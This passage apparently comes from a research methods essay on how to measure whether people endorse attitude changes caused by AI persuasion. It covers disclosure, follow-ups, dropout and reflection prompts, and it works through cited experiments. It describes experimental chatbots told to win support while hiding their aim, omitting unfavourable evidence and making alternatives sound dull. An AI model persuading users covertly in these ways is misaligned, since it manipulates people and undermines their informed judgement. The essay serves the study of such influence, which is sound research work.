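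People also need to know how the AI presented the alternatives. In Salvi and colleagues' study, the tactics most closely associated with choosing a promoted book were describing the other books flatly and adding caveats about them. A reader who learns only that the AI promoted the thriller she chose might not suspect that it also made the detective novel sound dull.

It is harder to decide whether to tell Karim what the four missing findings were. He may need them to judge his view properly, but they are also new arguments against the charge, so including them would mix the reveal with further persuasion, as the correction after the misleading conversations about conspiracy theories did. The safest course is to reveal the influence without the findings, measure his attitude, then give him the findings and measure it again. The first measurement shows how people react to learning about the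 influence, and any further change shows how they react to the evidence the AI withheld.

Researchers should describe what happened without judging it, so that the participant can decide for herself what to think of the change in her attitude. For example, they can say "the AI had instructions to hide its aim" instead of "the AI manipulated you." An apology for the deception is appropriate, but researchers can give it after the final rating, since it implies that they have harmed her.

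### Checking that people understood it

People can remember a disclosure without understanding it. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment remembered the AI label, but it had no effect. Salvi and colleagues warned people about promoted books, yet most of those people later said they had noticed no bias. A good way to check understanding is therefore to have participants apply what they have read. Researchers might ask Karim which side the AI was told to support, what it was told to hide, and where in his conversation it did so.

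These questions should come before the final rating, so that anyone who answers wrongly can reread the explanation first. The control group should answer similar questions about its own version of the reveal, because a quiz about an AI campaign may itself affect how people see the charge. The analysis should include everyone, even people who never answer correctly, because dropping them would undo the random assignment.

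Researchers should ask separately whether participants believed the explanation, and only after the final rating, because asking how likely it is to be true suggests that it might be false. A scale from 0 to 100 is better than a yes or no, since many people will be unsure. If belief is low in a pilot study, the researchers could show participants the same AI arguing for school uniforms under one set of instructions and against them under another. This demonstrates that the AI argues for whichever side it is told to, without adding any new arguments about the charge.

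Researchers can also randomly assign people to read a short or a detailed description of the influence. If a 6-point shift remains in both groups, a lack of detail probably isn't what keeps the shift in place. If 6 points remain after the short description but only 3 after the detailed one, the short description made people seem more content with their new views than they were.

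## Following people up over weeks and months

A minute after the reveal, Karim's rating is partly a reaction to the surprise. Later he may calm down and go back to 55, or think it over and drop to 40. Measuring the same attitude again days, weeks or months after the exposure can detect either change. If some participants have not yet had the reveal, the follow-up also shows how long a shift lasts when it hasn't been explained to people, and so how long an unwelcome one would keep affecting what they say and do.

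Whether an attitude change lasts is, by itself, a poor guide to whether the person would endorse it. Karim may return to 40 only because he has forgotten the traffic figures, or stay at 55 only because nobody has told him what the chatbot left out.

Researchers can test whether an attitude shift faded because people forgot their reasons for it. Before the follow-up rating, they could show a random half of each group, exposed and control, a few neutral cues such as "noise", "shop takings" and "bus times". If the cues bring the shift back in the exposed group but don't change the control group's ratings, the exposed people had probably forgotten their reasons rather than rejected them.

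### Three ways of agreeing

In 1958 the social psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three ways people come to agree with someone. In compliance, a person says she agrees in order to win approval or avoid trouble, but doesn't believe the view. In identification, she believes it, but only as part of a relationship that matters to her, for example with someone she admires. In internalisation, she adopts the view because its content fits her own values.

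Kelman tested this on Black college students in the American South shortly before the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation. They heard a recorded argument for keeping some colleges all-Black. Depending on the group, the speaker was someone who controlled college funding, a popular student leader or an expert on the subject. The students filled in one questionnaire that the speaker would supposedly read, an anonymous one straight afterwards, and a third in an unrelated setting one or two weeks later. Agreement with the powerful speaker appeared mainly on the first questionnaire. Agreement with the student leader also appeared on the anonymous one but had faded by the third, while agreement with the expert lasted through all three.

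A follow-up about the congestion charge works like Kelman's third questionnaire if the invitation doesn't mention the chatbot and the survey looks nothing like the chat. Being polite to the AI or having liked it should then no longer affect people's answers much. To check, researchers could remind a random half of the participants of the chatbot just before they answer. If the attitude shift is larger in that half, some of it depends on their relationship with the chatbot.

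An attitude change that remains is more likely to be internalised, but the person may still not endorse it. Karim could internalise his support because quieter streets matter to him, and still object on learning that the chatbot had hidden four findings. Identification can also last as long as the relationship does. Someone who talks to an assistant every evening is constantly reminded of it, while a participant in a one-off experiment never uses the chatbot again.

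### Ten months after the argument

Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion contest, in which they limited one AI to human speed, also included an unusually long follow-up. In three of its experiments, people rated one of ten British policy proposals, then had a text conversation with an AI, a human persuader or, in the control group, an AI that discussed something non-political. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, fundraising canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did. It moved people 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

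In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, between five and ten months after the conversations. Of the 4,055 people in those three experiments, 2,782 rated their proposals again.

| | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

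By the follow-up, the AI's effect had shrunk to about 14% of its original size. Given the interval for the later figure, the true share could be from about 3% to 26%. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered the follow-up, so its results deserve a little less confidence than the original ones.

Both columns cover the same conversations. Nearly a third of the participants did not return, and if the first column had included them, the drop might have occurred because the most persuaded people stayed away. Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers reweighted the data and calculated bounds for unequal dropout. These checks support the comparison between AI and humans, but the 1.9 points come from a comparison with the control group, so they also depend on whether similar people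 returned in that group.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please the researchers. This is persuasive for the 1.9 points that remained, since few people would remember in September what the researchers had hoped to hear the previous autumn. The argument doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared, which could have been anything from a sincere change of mind to politeness toward the researchers.

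Other follow-ups have found that effects fade more slowly. In the levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the debunking experiments, belief in conspiracy theories had not detectably recovered after two months. These results can't be treated as points on a single decay curve, because the topics, models and participants differ. People hear both sides of a policy debate all year, while someone who has stopped believing a theory about the moon landings may rarely come across a new argument for it.

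A follow-up should also ask how sure people are of their views, because someone could return to her old rating but hold the view less firmly than before. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence of strengthening.

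### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which the AI argued at length. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to ordinary life. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

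Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

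Such a small average could arise in two ways. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. If the policy came up with one user in ten and those users moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average would be 0.034. The average could be the same if everyone heard the arguments but hardly anyone accepted them. In the first case, the chatbot is as persuasive as ever when the policy comes up, and a company could make that happen more often by having the chatbot raise the subject.

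Researchers can use the chat logs to separate the two, provided that the analysis preserves the random assignment. The stealth chatbot and the unmodified one should behave alike until the policy first comes up, so which chatbot a person has cannot affect whether it comes up. Researchers can therefore take everyone who discussed the policy at least once and compare the two groups. Comparing people who discussed it often with people who discussed it rarely would not be fair, because a chatbot that argues about the policy may prolong the discussion.

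The gap between 0.034 and 0.36 is also partly due to timing. The open conversation came at the end, when some of the stealth chatbot's arguments could have been weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded to 14% of its original size, as in the persuasion contest, about 0.05 standard deviations would be left. The 14% figure comes from different people and topics, but the effects of one open conversation and two months of hints could be similar in size by the following year.

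Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that experiments give AI an easy audience because participants have volunteered their attention. One campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots. Even if each person who replied had moved by 12.9 points, the average shift across all the targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points. This is good evidence about chatbots that text strangers, but weaker evidence about assistants that people already consult and trust.

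Hidden influence in daily use is the kind that people would most plausibly want to take back, but the shift Kalla found is so small that it is almost impossible to separate the part people would keep from the part they would withdraw on learning of the influence. With about 1,050 people in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce that, but probably not enough to measure a withdrawn half of 0.034. Laboratory conversations remain useful because they produce a shift large enough to study. Researchers should present the laboratory results as evidence about how people react to learning of an influence, and use other evidence to estimate how often such influence occurs.

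### Change without an argument

Kalla used a chatbot to try to change people's views with arguments. Daily use of AI can also change what people want without any arguments, and those effects look larger.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day experiment run with OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they chose. At the start and end of the experiment, they answered separate questions about whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human to discuss personal issues with.

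| Daily conversations | Would choose an AI: start → end | Would choose a human: start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Confiding in a chatbot every day made people more inclined to confide in one. Daily use alone did not have this effect, since the non-personal group hardly changed. In two shorter experiments in the same paper, people spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those assigned to an AI would choose an AI the next time, compared with 46% of those assigned to a stranger.

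The results of the 28-day experiment call for caution because the personal group was already 11 points keener on AI than the non-personal group before any conversations took place. If the groups were of similar size, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred studies. The gap may be due to selection, since the researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, excluding those who missed daily tasks or surveys or used the chatbot too little. People who dislike telling a machine about their troubles would be more likely to drop out if they were assigned only personal topics.

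Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preference, and the difference between the groups remained clear. If the starting gap arose by chance, the result is stronger than it looks, because a group that starts unusually high should drift down rather than rise by another 11.6 points. If selective dropout caused the gap, the people who stayed may have been those who would have liked the experience anyway, and adjusting for their first answer can't fully correct for that.

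The chatbot had no instructions to win anyone over, so researchers would have nothing to disclose in an ordinary reveal. Some participants may have learned that it was a better listener than they expected, much as Ammann's Daniel learned to like jazz. Others may be closer to Finley, whose feed kept showing him jazz videos he hadn't asked for. Researchers could still tell participants how their answers had changed, that they had been randomly assigned personal topics, and that people assigned non-personal topics had not changed. Participants could then say whether they are glad to be keener on confiding in an AI and, separately, whether they mind being less keen on confiding in people.

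The last survey was on day 28, so nobody knows whether the new preference outlasted the daily chats. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used a design that could help answer this. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break made people slightly less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after they went back to using AI.

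Taking an AI away from people is a good way to study slow influence because many have already used one for years, so researchers can no longer give them a first exposure. It also interrupts a relationship that may be sustaining an attitude. If people's views on a subject they often discuss with an assistant change more during the break than the views of people who keep using it, the assistant was probably helping to maintain those views. However, participants know they have stopped using the AI and may guess what the researchers expect. People who depend heavily on an assistant may also refuse to take part.

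### People change their answers anyway

Some of the attitude change that a follow-up measures has nothing to do with the AI. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they stood to gain and how many children depended on them. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

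On average, these participants departed from their own usual answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, even though nobody tried to persuade them of anything. They were least consistent on pairs where many considerations pulled in different directions. Statistical models fitted to a person's choices in different sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, so some people's way of deciding seems to have changed as well. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 people who provided at least three valid sessions. They were probably more conscientious than the rest, so the general public may be even less consistent.

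Suppose that 550 of 1,000 people support the congestion charge after a persuasive chat, and that a month later one person in ten gives a different answer for no particular reason. Then 55 supporters become opponents and 45 opponents become supporters. Support falls only from 550 to 540, but a researcher who counts only the supporters who switched may report that a tenth of them had rejected the AI's influence.

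The control group shows how many reversals to expect without persuasion. Researchers can also ask the key question twice in one session, far apart and in slightly different words, as Keswani and colleagues did. If the two answers typically differ by 6 points on the 100-point scale, a 6-point drop at the follow-up is not evidence that a participant changed her mind.

### Choosing the dates

With only one follow-up, researchers cannot tell a shift that disappeared overnight from one that has been fading steadily. A reasonable minimum is three follow-ups, the first a few days after the exposure, when the surprise has worn off, the second about a month later, and the third after half a year or more. If a decision is coming, one measurement should fall just before it. If a referendum on the charge is six weeks away, Karim's view in week six matters far more than his view in month ten.

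Late measurements are expensive because smaller shifts require more participants. To measure a shift of 1.9 points with the same relative precision as one of 12.9, researchers need about 46 times as many people. The required number grows with the square of the ratio between the two shifts. Researchers who can afford only a few hundred participants should spend their money on the first month.

Each survey can also remind people of the subject and of their earlier answers. Researchers can measure the effect by randomly assigning some people to answer on all three dates and others only on the last. If both groups give similar final ratings, the extra surveys had little effect on them.

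Events between surveys can change what a question means. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written material could protect American voters from election misinformation. They surveyed 5,432 people in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election and 4,385 in the week after it. The groups stayed comparable because the election happened to all of them, but doubting an election before it takes place is different from doubting one that your candidate has just won.

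An outside event can also look like fading. If a newspaper publishes the unfavourable findings on congestion charges in week three, both the control group and the exposed group will read them. The exposed group's chat left these findings out, so its ratings may drop towards the control group's even though nobody has forgotten anything. Researchers should therefore keep a dated log of relevant news, written before they look at the results, and ask participants what they have heard about the charge since the last survey. It also helps to recruit people over several weeks, so that the same article reaches some of them three days after the chat and others after a month.

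### People who do not come back

Unequal dropout can make a shift appear to grow. Suppose half of the exposed group moved by 20 points and enjoyed the chat, while the other half did not move and found it irritating. The average shift is 10 points. If 90% of the first half and 60% of the second return a month later, and nobody has changed their mind since, the average among those who return is 12 points. Unequal dropout is especially harmful in a study of endorsement, because the people who most resent an influence may be the least willing to answer more questions about it.

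Preventing dropout is better than correcting for it afterward. Researchers can pay more for the follow-up than for the first session, send reminders, and give every group the same invitation, with no mention of AI. They should also invite people who left the first session early.

Some participants will still miss the follow-up. Equal return rates are reassuring, but the exposed group may have lost its angriest members and the control group its busiest. Researchers can check for this by comparing the returners in each group on their baseline answers and on how much their attitudes changed on the first day. They can then give more weight to returners who resemble the missing people. If only half of the young participants come back, for example, each one who does counts double. This works for age or initial attitude, but it can't correct for anything the researchers did not measure.

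Calculating bounds on the shift requires fewer assumptions. Suppose 80% of the control group and 70% of the exposed group return. About an eighth of the returning controls are then people whose counterparts in the exposed group dropped out. Researchers can remove the eighth of returning controls with the highest ratings and calculate the shift, then do the same with the lowest eighth. The true shift for people who would have returned from either group lies between the two results, as long as the exposure only discouraged people from returning. If the lower result is well above zero, unequal dropout alone cannot explain the shift.

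### Placing the reveal before or after the delay

A reveal on the first day and a reveal a month later answer different questions. The early one shows whether people's reaction to the news lasts. The late one shows whether they stand by a view that they have lived with for a while, although it means leaving them deceived for longer, which an ethics committee has to approve. A large study can randomise this as well. Here are the shifts it might find, each relative to a control group that got its own version of the reveal at the same time:

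| | Shift on the first day | Shift after a month |
|---|---|---|
| No reveal before the rating | 10 | 5 |
| Reveal on the first day | 6 | 3 |
| Reveal after a month, just before the rating | not applicable | 4 |

The first row shows that 5 points of the shift would have faded without a reveal. Without that row, a researcher would see the shift fall from 10 before the reveal to 3 a month after it, and would wrongly conclude that people had withdrawn all 7 points. Compared with the first row, the early reveal lowers the shift by 4 points on the first day and 2 after a month. That is 40% of the shift both times, so the reaction to the early reveal has held. The late reveal removes only 1 point out of 5. People may have found their own reasons for the view by then, or they may remember the chat too dimly to be angry about it.

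If the early-reveal group instead shows a shift of 5 after a month, the same as people who never had a reveal, the withdrawal has worn off. People may have cooled down and decided that the view was sound after all, or they may have forgotten the reveal faster than the arguments, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. To find out which, researchers can remind a random half of the group about the reveal just before the rating, provided that the control group gets its own reminder. If the reminder makes the shift drop again, people had forgotten the reveal, and if it makes no difference, they have probably come to terms with the change.

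### Reading the four patterns

The first-day reveal and the month without a reveal together give four patterns. The figures below assume a total shift of 10 points on the first day.

| Pattern | Shift after a first-day reveal | Shift after a month without a reveal | Likely reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting and surviving | 9 | 8 | People hold the new view and accept how they came to it | Perseverance, or a reveal that was too vague |
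| Lasting and withdrawn | 2 | 8 | Left alone, people go on holding a view that they would give up if they knew its cause | Resentment or demand effects on the day |
| Fading and surviving | 9 | 1 | People accepted the change but later forgot their reasons | Reluctance to contradict an answer they had just given |
| Fading and withdrawn | 2 | 1 | The change was shallow, perhaps compliance with a persuasive partner | A news event that reversed the shift, along with resentment |

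The lasting and withdrawn pattern is the most worrying, and a study that measured only persistence would count it as a success for the AI. Before reporting this pattern, researchers should follow up the people who had the early reveal to check that the withdrawal lasts. If their shift is still close to 2 after a month, a burst of anger is unlikely to explain the withdrawal.

A shift in attitude can do harm even if it later fades. In a fourth experiment of the persuasion contest, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they donated, but the charity still had the first donations. Similarly, if the congestion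 charge goes to a vote three days after Karim's chat, his return to 40 by the spring will come too late to affect the result.

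## Asking people to reflect and judge the change

Even with repeated measurements, researchers can only infer from Karim's ratings whether he endorses the change, but they can also ask him. After the reveal, they can show him his first rating, 40, and his later rating, 55, and ask which he wants to keep. They can ask him to think about the charge before he answers, judge the change by what he said earlier about being influenced, or offer him money to go through it again. However, each of these procedures may also influence him.

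### Showing the old answer beside the new one

Economists have a similar problem when they want to know which of a person's contradictory choices she stands by. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 students to make imaginary retirement investments. The software presented the same gamble in different ways, for example as two 50% chances in a row or as a single 25% chance. In that example, about a quarter of the students chose differently depending on the presentation, which shouldn't matter. The researchers then showed students their conflicting choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense for the choices to differ.

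Among the 237 students who took part in two sessions, 46.0% of these conflicts ended with a student changing a choice to make the pair consistent. To check whether students would change any answer a researcher queried, the software also asked about pairs that already agreed. Students changed only 1.9% of those, which rules out a general readiness to change answers, though some may still have revised conflicting pairs to look consistent.

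For Karim, the screen might read:

> You rated the congestion charge at 40 before the conversation and 55 afterwards. Which number best represents your view now? You can choose 40, 55 or any other number, or say that you don't know.

The wording uses "and" because "but" hints that the participant has made an error. Benjamin and colleagues used "but" on their own screens and later advised against it for this reason. They also randomised which of the two choices appeared at the top, so half of the participants here should see the new answer first. Their students could keep both choices, change either one or swap both, which made it harder to guess what the researchers wanted. Letting Karim enter any number also makes this harder to guess.

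Researchers can adapt the matching-pairs check by also showing Karim his two answers about school meals, a topic the chatbot never mentioned. If he goes back to his first answer there too, he may think of first answers as the proper ones. Everyone should see these screens, including the control group and people whose ratings didn't change, to preserve the random assignment.

Researchers can also ask Karim Frankfurt's question, which is what view he would prefer to have. Someone might rate her current view at 55 and her preferred view at 40, because she still finds the chatbot's case convincing but wishes she didn't. Her current rating stays at 55, so the withdrawn shift doesn't detect that she would prefer a different view.

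### Listing reasons and considering the opposite

A participant who has just had a surprise may pick a number without much thought. A reflection prompt slows her down by making her think about her attitude or its causes before she answers again. The simplest one asks for reasons:

> Please write down whatever comes to mind about the congestion charge, whether it is for, against or neither. You can leave boxes empty.

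There is some evidence that writing down reasons weakens the influence of wording. In experiments that Benjamin and colleagues review, people chose between policies described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Miller and Fagley found in 1991 that the difference in choices between the two descriptions disappeared when people first wrote down their reasons. Sieck and Yates found in 1997 that doing so reduced such differences in three experiments but did not remove them.

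Neither pair of researchers analysed what people had written. A study of AI influence should, because researchers can compare people's reasons with the transcript. If all four of Karim's reasons come from the chatbot, in the order it gave them, he has mostly been recalling the conversation.

Another prompt asks people to consider the opposite view, for example by imagining that they had given a rating of 25 and explaining why. This makes them search for considerations that a one-sided chatbot left out. It is safer to have everyone make the best case for a low rating and the best case for a high one, in random order, than to have them argue against their own position. Arguing against their own position would bias the results, because more of the exposed group gave ratings above 50 and would have to argue against the charge, while more of the control group would have to argue for it. The two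 groups' ratings could then move closer together even if nobody minded what the AI had done.

Researchers should still measure the result by people's ratings of the charge rather than their opinion of the arguments. Benjamin and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment in which Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against following a rule of rational choice. On one of the two problems, most people followed the rule even though they found the argument against it more convincing. Karim could similarly admit that the case against the charge is stronger than he had thought and keep his rating at 55.

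### When reflection changes the attitude

The main objection to this method is that reflection may create a new attitude instead of revealing what a person thinks of the old one. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who didn't. This result alone is not a serious problem, since people can reasonably disagree with experts about which jam they like.

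A later experiment let people judge their own choices. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed five posters to 43 women at an American university. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, mostly of cats. About half the women wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and chose one to take home.

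Of the women who had not analysed their reasons, 95% took one of the paintings, compared with 64% of those who had. Both groups liked their posters about equally when they chose them, but when a researcher phoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied.

Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adopt the attitude those reasons imply. It is easier to say why a cat on a rope is funny than why water lilies are beautiful. Once the poster has been on the wall for a while, the reasons fade and people's original preference returns. The effect seemed strongest among women who had taken few art courses, though the experiment was too small to be sure of that. Many people have thought as little about congestion charges as these women had about art, and the cost of a toll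 is much easier to put into words than the pleasure of a quiet street.

When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students why they had revised a choice, 45.7% of the answers were that the first choice had been a mistake, and 38.4% were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers take the second answer to mean that the students had come to understand their preferences better, but it could equally mean that the procedure had changed those preferences.

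However, those students' choices in the two sessions, held weeks apart, agreed slightly more often after they reconsidered (72.2% of the time) than before (68.1%). The poster experiment would suggest the opposite, that reflection makes choices less stable. The results may differ because people can check two descriptions of one gamble against each other, but have no similar way to check a taste in posters. An attitude to a road charge involves both facts and tastes, so researchers can't assume that reflecting on it is harmless.

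They can measure the harm by giving the control group the same prompt, and by comparing two prompts. Wilson and colleagues point to evidence that attending to a feeling, without trying to explain it, does not disrupt attitudes in the way that analysing reasons does. So one randomly chosen part of each group could list reasons, another could spend a minute noticing how they feel about the charge, and the rest could go straight to the rating. Every group has had its own version of the reveal:

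| | Control group | Exposed group | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection prompt | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| Listing reasons | 47 | 51 | 4 |
| Noticing feelings | 50 | 56 | 6 |

Listing reasons lowered the exposed group's average from 56 to 51, but it also lowered ratings by three points among people whom no AI had persuaded. Only the other two points reflect people taking back the AI's influence, so a researcher who looked only at the exposed group could overstate the reduction as five points. Among people who noticed their feelings instead, the shift did not shrink. The surviving shift is therefore 4 or 6 points, depending on how people reflect. Since nothing in the data makes either prompt the correct one, researchers should report both figures.

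Researchers should also ask again weeks later, without a prompt, because the regret in the poster experiment took time to appear. Benjamin and colleagues suggest letting participants reverse a reconsidered choice. If Karim picked 40, a later survey could show him both numbers and ask whether he wants to keep 40 or return to 55. If many people switch back, their first reconsidered answers were probably a passing effect of the prompt.

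A plain page of text should give the instructions for all of this, though it would be convenient to have a chatbot interview Karim about his reasons. The chatbot's questions could steer him, and it might change his meaning when it rewords what he says, as language models did with students' essays. To test whether an AI can help people reflect, researchers can randomly assign participants to the chatbot or the page.

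### Saying in advance what influence is acceptable

Asking a changed person to judge the change is circular. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking Karim before the exposure what kinds of influence he would accept, then showing him his answer after the reveal.

The closest precedent is an experiment in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), which asked 110 participants, mostly students, whether they wanted certain rules to choose between lotteries for them. One rule was that anyone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. On average, about 85% accepted each of the six main rules, and about 11% accepted the opposite rules.

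The participants then chose between real lotteries and often broke the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't (30% and 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance). Agreeing to a principle in advance is therefore a poor predictor of whether a person will follow it, and someone who says that flattery would never work on her may be as susceptible to it as anyone else.

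Nielsen and Rehbeck next showed people each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. People could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%.

A study of AI influence can borrow this design. Weeks before the exposure, participants say how acceptable they would find an AI that gives accurate evidence for one side, one that agrees with them in order to win them over, and one that leaves out evidence against its case. After the reveal, Karim's screen might read:

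> In March you said that you would not accept an AI that leaves out evidence against its case. The AI you talked to left out such evidence. You rated the charge at 40 before the conversation and at 55 after it. You can change your rating, what you said in March, both or neither.

If Karim lowers his rating, he is applying a standard he held before the AI could affect it, which is stronger evidence than a standard he thinks of on the spot. If he changes his statement instead, he may have learned that omissions bother him less than he expected, or the conversation may have made him more tolerant. He may also leave both as they are. This would not be a contradiction, as it is in the lottery case when a student accepts a rule and then breaks it, because Karim can object to what the chatbot did and still think the charge is a good idea. The screen therefore shouldn't imply that he needs to correct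 anything.

Later work gives good reason for caution about the precedent. When Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version online with 500 people and a single rule, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, but they did the same for its opposite. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine re-analysed the laboratory data in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026) and found that people clearly favoured the rule over its opposite for only two of the six rules. They then tested one of the two on 451 new participants. On average, people who had accepted the rule and broken it changed their choices to fit it in 21% of cases, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This confirms the original result for that rule, but the effect was much smaller.

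In the same replication, however, 51% of the participants had initially accepted the opposite rule. Online participants apparently agree with much of what a researcher shows them. A list of statements about AI should therefore include some opposites, such as "I would prefer an AI to hide which side it is on." If half of the participants accept that statement too, their other answers are very weak evidence of their views.

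Bayle and colleagues suspect that people correct themselves less when a rule is complicated, because they can't see how their choice conflicts with it. Concrete statements should help, since it is easier to compare a transcript with "I would accept an AI that leaves out evidence" than with "I want AI to respect my autonomy."

Asking about influence beforehand may also put people on their guard. The statements therefore need the same precautions as the baseline question, with similar statements about advertisers, doctors and friends as filler items.

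### Putting a price on more of the same

All the answers so far cost participants nothing. Another approach is to offer them more of the same influence and measure how much they would pay for it, or how much money they would require to accept it.

Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, did something similar with home energy reports, which compare a household's energy use with that of others to encourage people to use less. In a field experiment, they sent households introductory reports, then measured how much the households were willing to pay to keep getting them. They concluded that the reports did more good than harm, but that the usual way of evaluating them, which ignores the costs to recipients, overstated the benefits by a factor of 3.7. An influence can therefore work as intended and still be much less welcome than its effect on behaviour suggests.

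They used a price list, which works like this in a study with chatbots. Karim has to have one more conversation, about a parking scheme, and can choose between two chatbots. One is again instructed to win his support and hide that aim. The other has no side to argue for. Each line of the list offers a different payment for talking to the persuasive chatbot, from £3 less than for the other to £3 more, and Karim marks which chatbot he would choose. The computer then draws one line at random and carries out his choice. His answers can't affect which line it draws, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. If he chooses the persuasive chatbot only when it pays at least 75p more, he needs roughly 75p extra to put up with it.

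Both options take the same time and cover the same subject, so boredom with chatbots in general doesn't affect the price. The subject is new because Karim has already heard the arguments about the congestion charge and may not want to hear them again, however much he liked them. With a writing assistant, researchers could offer to leave the biased version on for another week, which is closer to the energy reports.

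Researchers should have a random half of the exposed group fill in the list before the reveal and the other half after it. Suppose the first half would pay an average of 20p for the persuasive chatbot, while the second half would want to be paid 60p to accept it. The reveal has then lowered the chatbot's average value by 80p. The control group can also fill in the list, after reading the reveal and a sample conversation. They haven't been persuaded by the chatbot, so if they want £1.50 where exposed people want 60p, the conversation may have made people more accepting of such treatment. The gap could also arise because the chatbot sounds worse than it is.

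A price can't replace the choice between 40 and 55, because it only measures how someone feels about having another conversation. Karim may be glad he came to support the charge but still want to be paid before letting a chatbot try to persuade him again. Someone else may enjoy the chatbot's company enough to pay for another hour with it, even though she immediately returned to her old view of the charge.

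### What Karim's choice would show

Suppose Karim has read the reveal, shown that he understood it by answering questions, and written down his reasons. His two answers are now on the screen.

If he picks 40, the simplest explanation is that he rejects the change now that he knows how it came about. He might also pick it because he is angry, because he thinks the researchers hope for it, or because his first answer seems more truly his own. His answer about school meals helps check the last of these explanations. A later survey that doesn't mention his old ratings is a better test of whether 40 is his view, since he could easily type the number without changing his mind.

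Returning to 40 may also undo more than the AI's influence. In the example where the control group drifted from 40 to 43 without persuasion, an average participant who wanted to cancel only the AI's influence would choose 43, but she has no way of knowing that. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that everyone who picks the old number is rejecting only the AI's influence.

If he picks 55, he has kept the new view even though he knew where it came from and could easily have gone back to his old one. That is much better evidence that he endorses the change than a rating that merely stayed the same. The evidence would be stronger still if he had said in advance that he would accept this kind of influence, and if he had some reasons that the chatbot never gave him.

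But Karim may be rationalising, finding reasons for a view that he would hold without them. People in the choice blindness experiments argued fluently for answers they had never given, so a good explanation from him proves little. He may also defend the view because he doesn't want to admit that a chatbot fooled him, or because of belief perseverance, the tendency to keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited.

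One way to find out is to ask him, before he learns what the chatbot left out, what evidence would lower his rating. Suppose he says he would change his mind if shops lost customers, and one of the four missing findings is that they did in one city. If he then lowers his rating, his reasons had some influence on it. If he stays at 55 and explains that shops were never the point, he looks more like someone defending a number. A single case is weak evidence, because people do discover what matters to them by being asked. It would be stronger evidence if exposed participants dismissed the evidence they had said would change their minds more often than control participants who had started out equally favourable.

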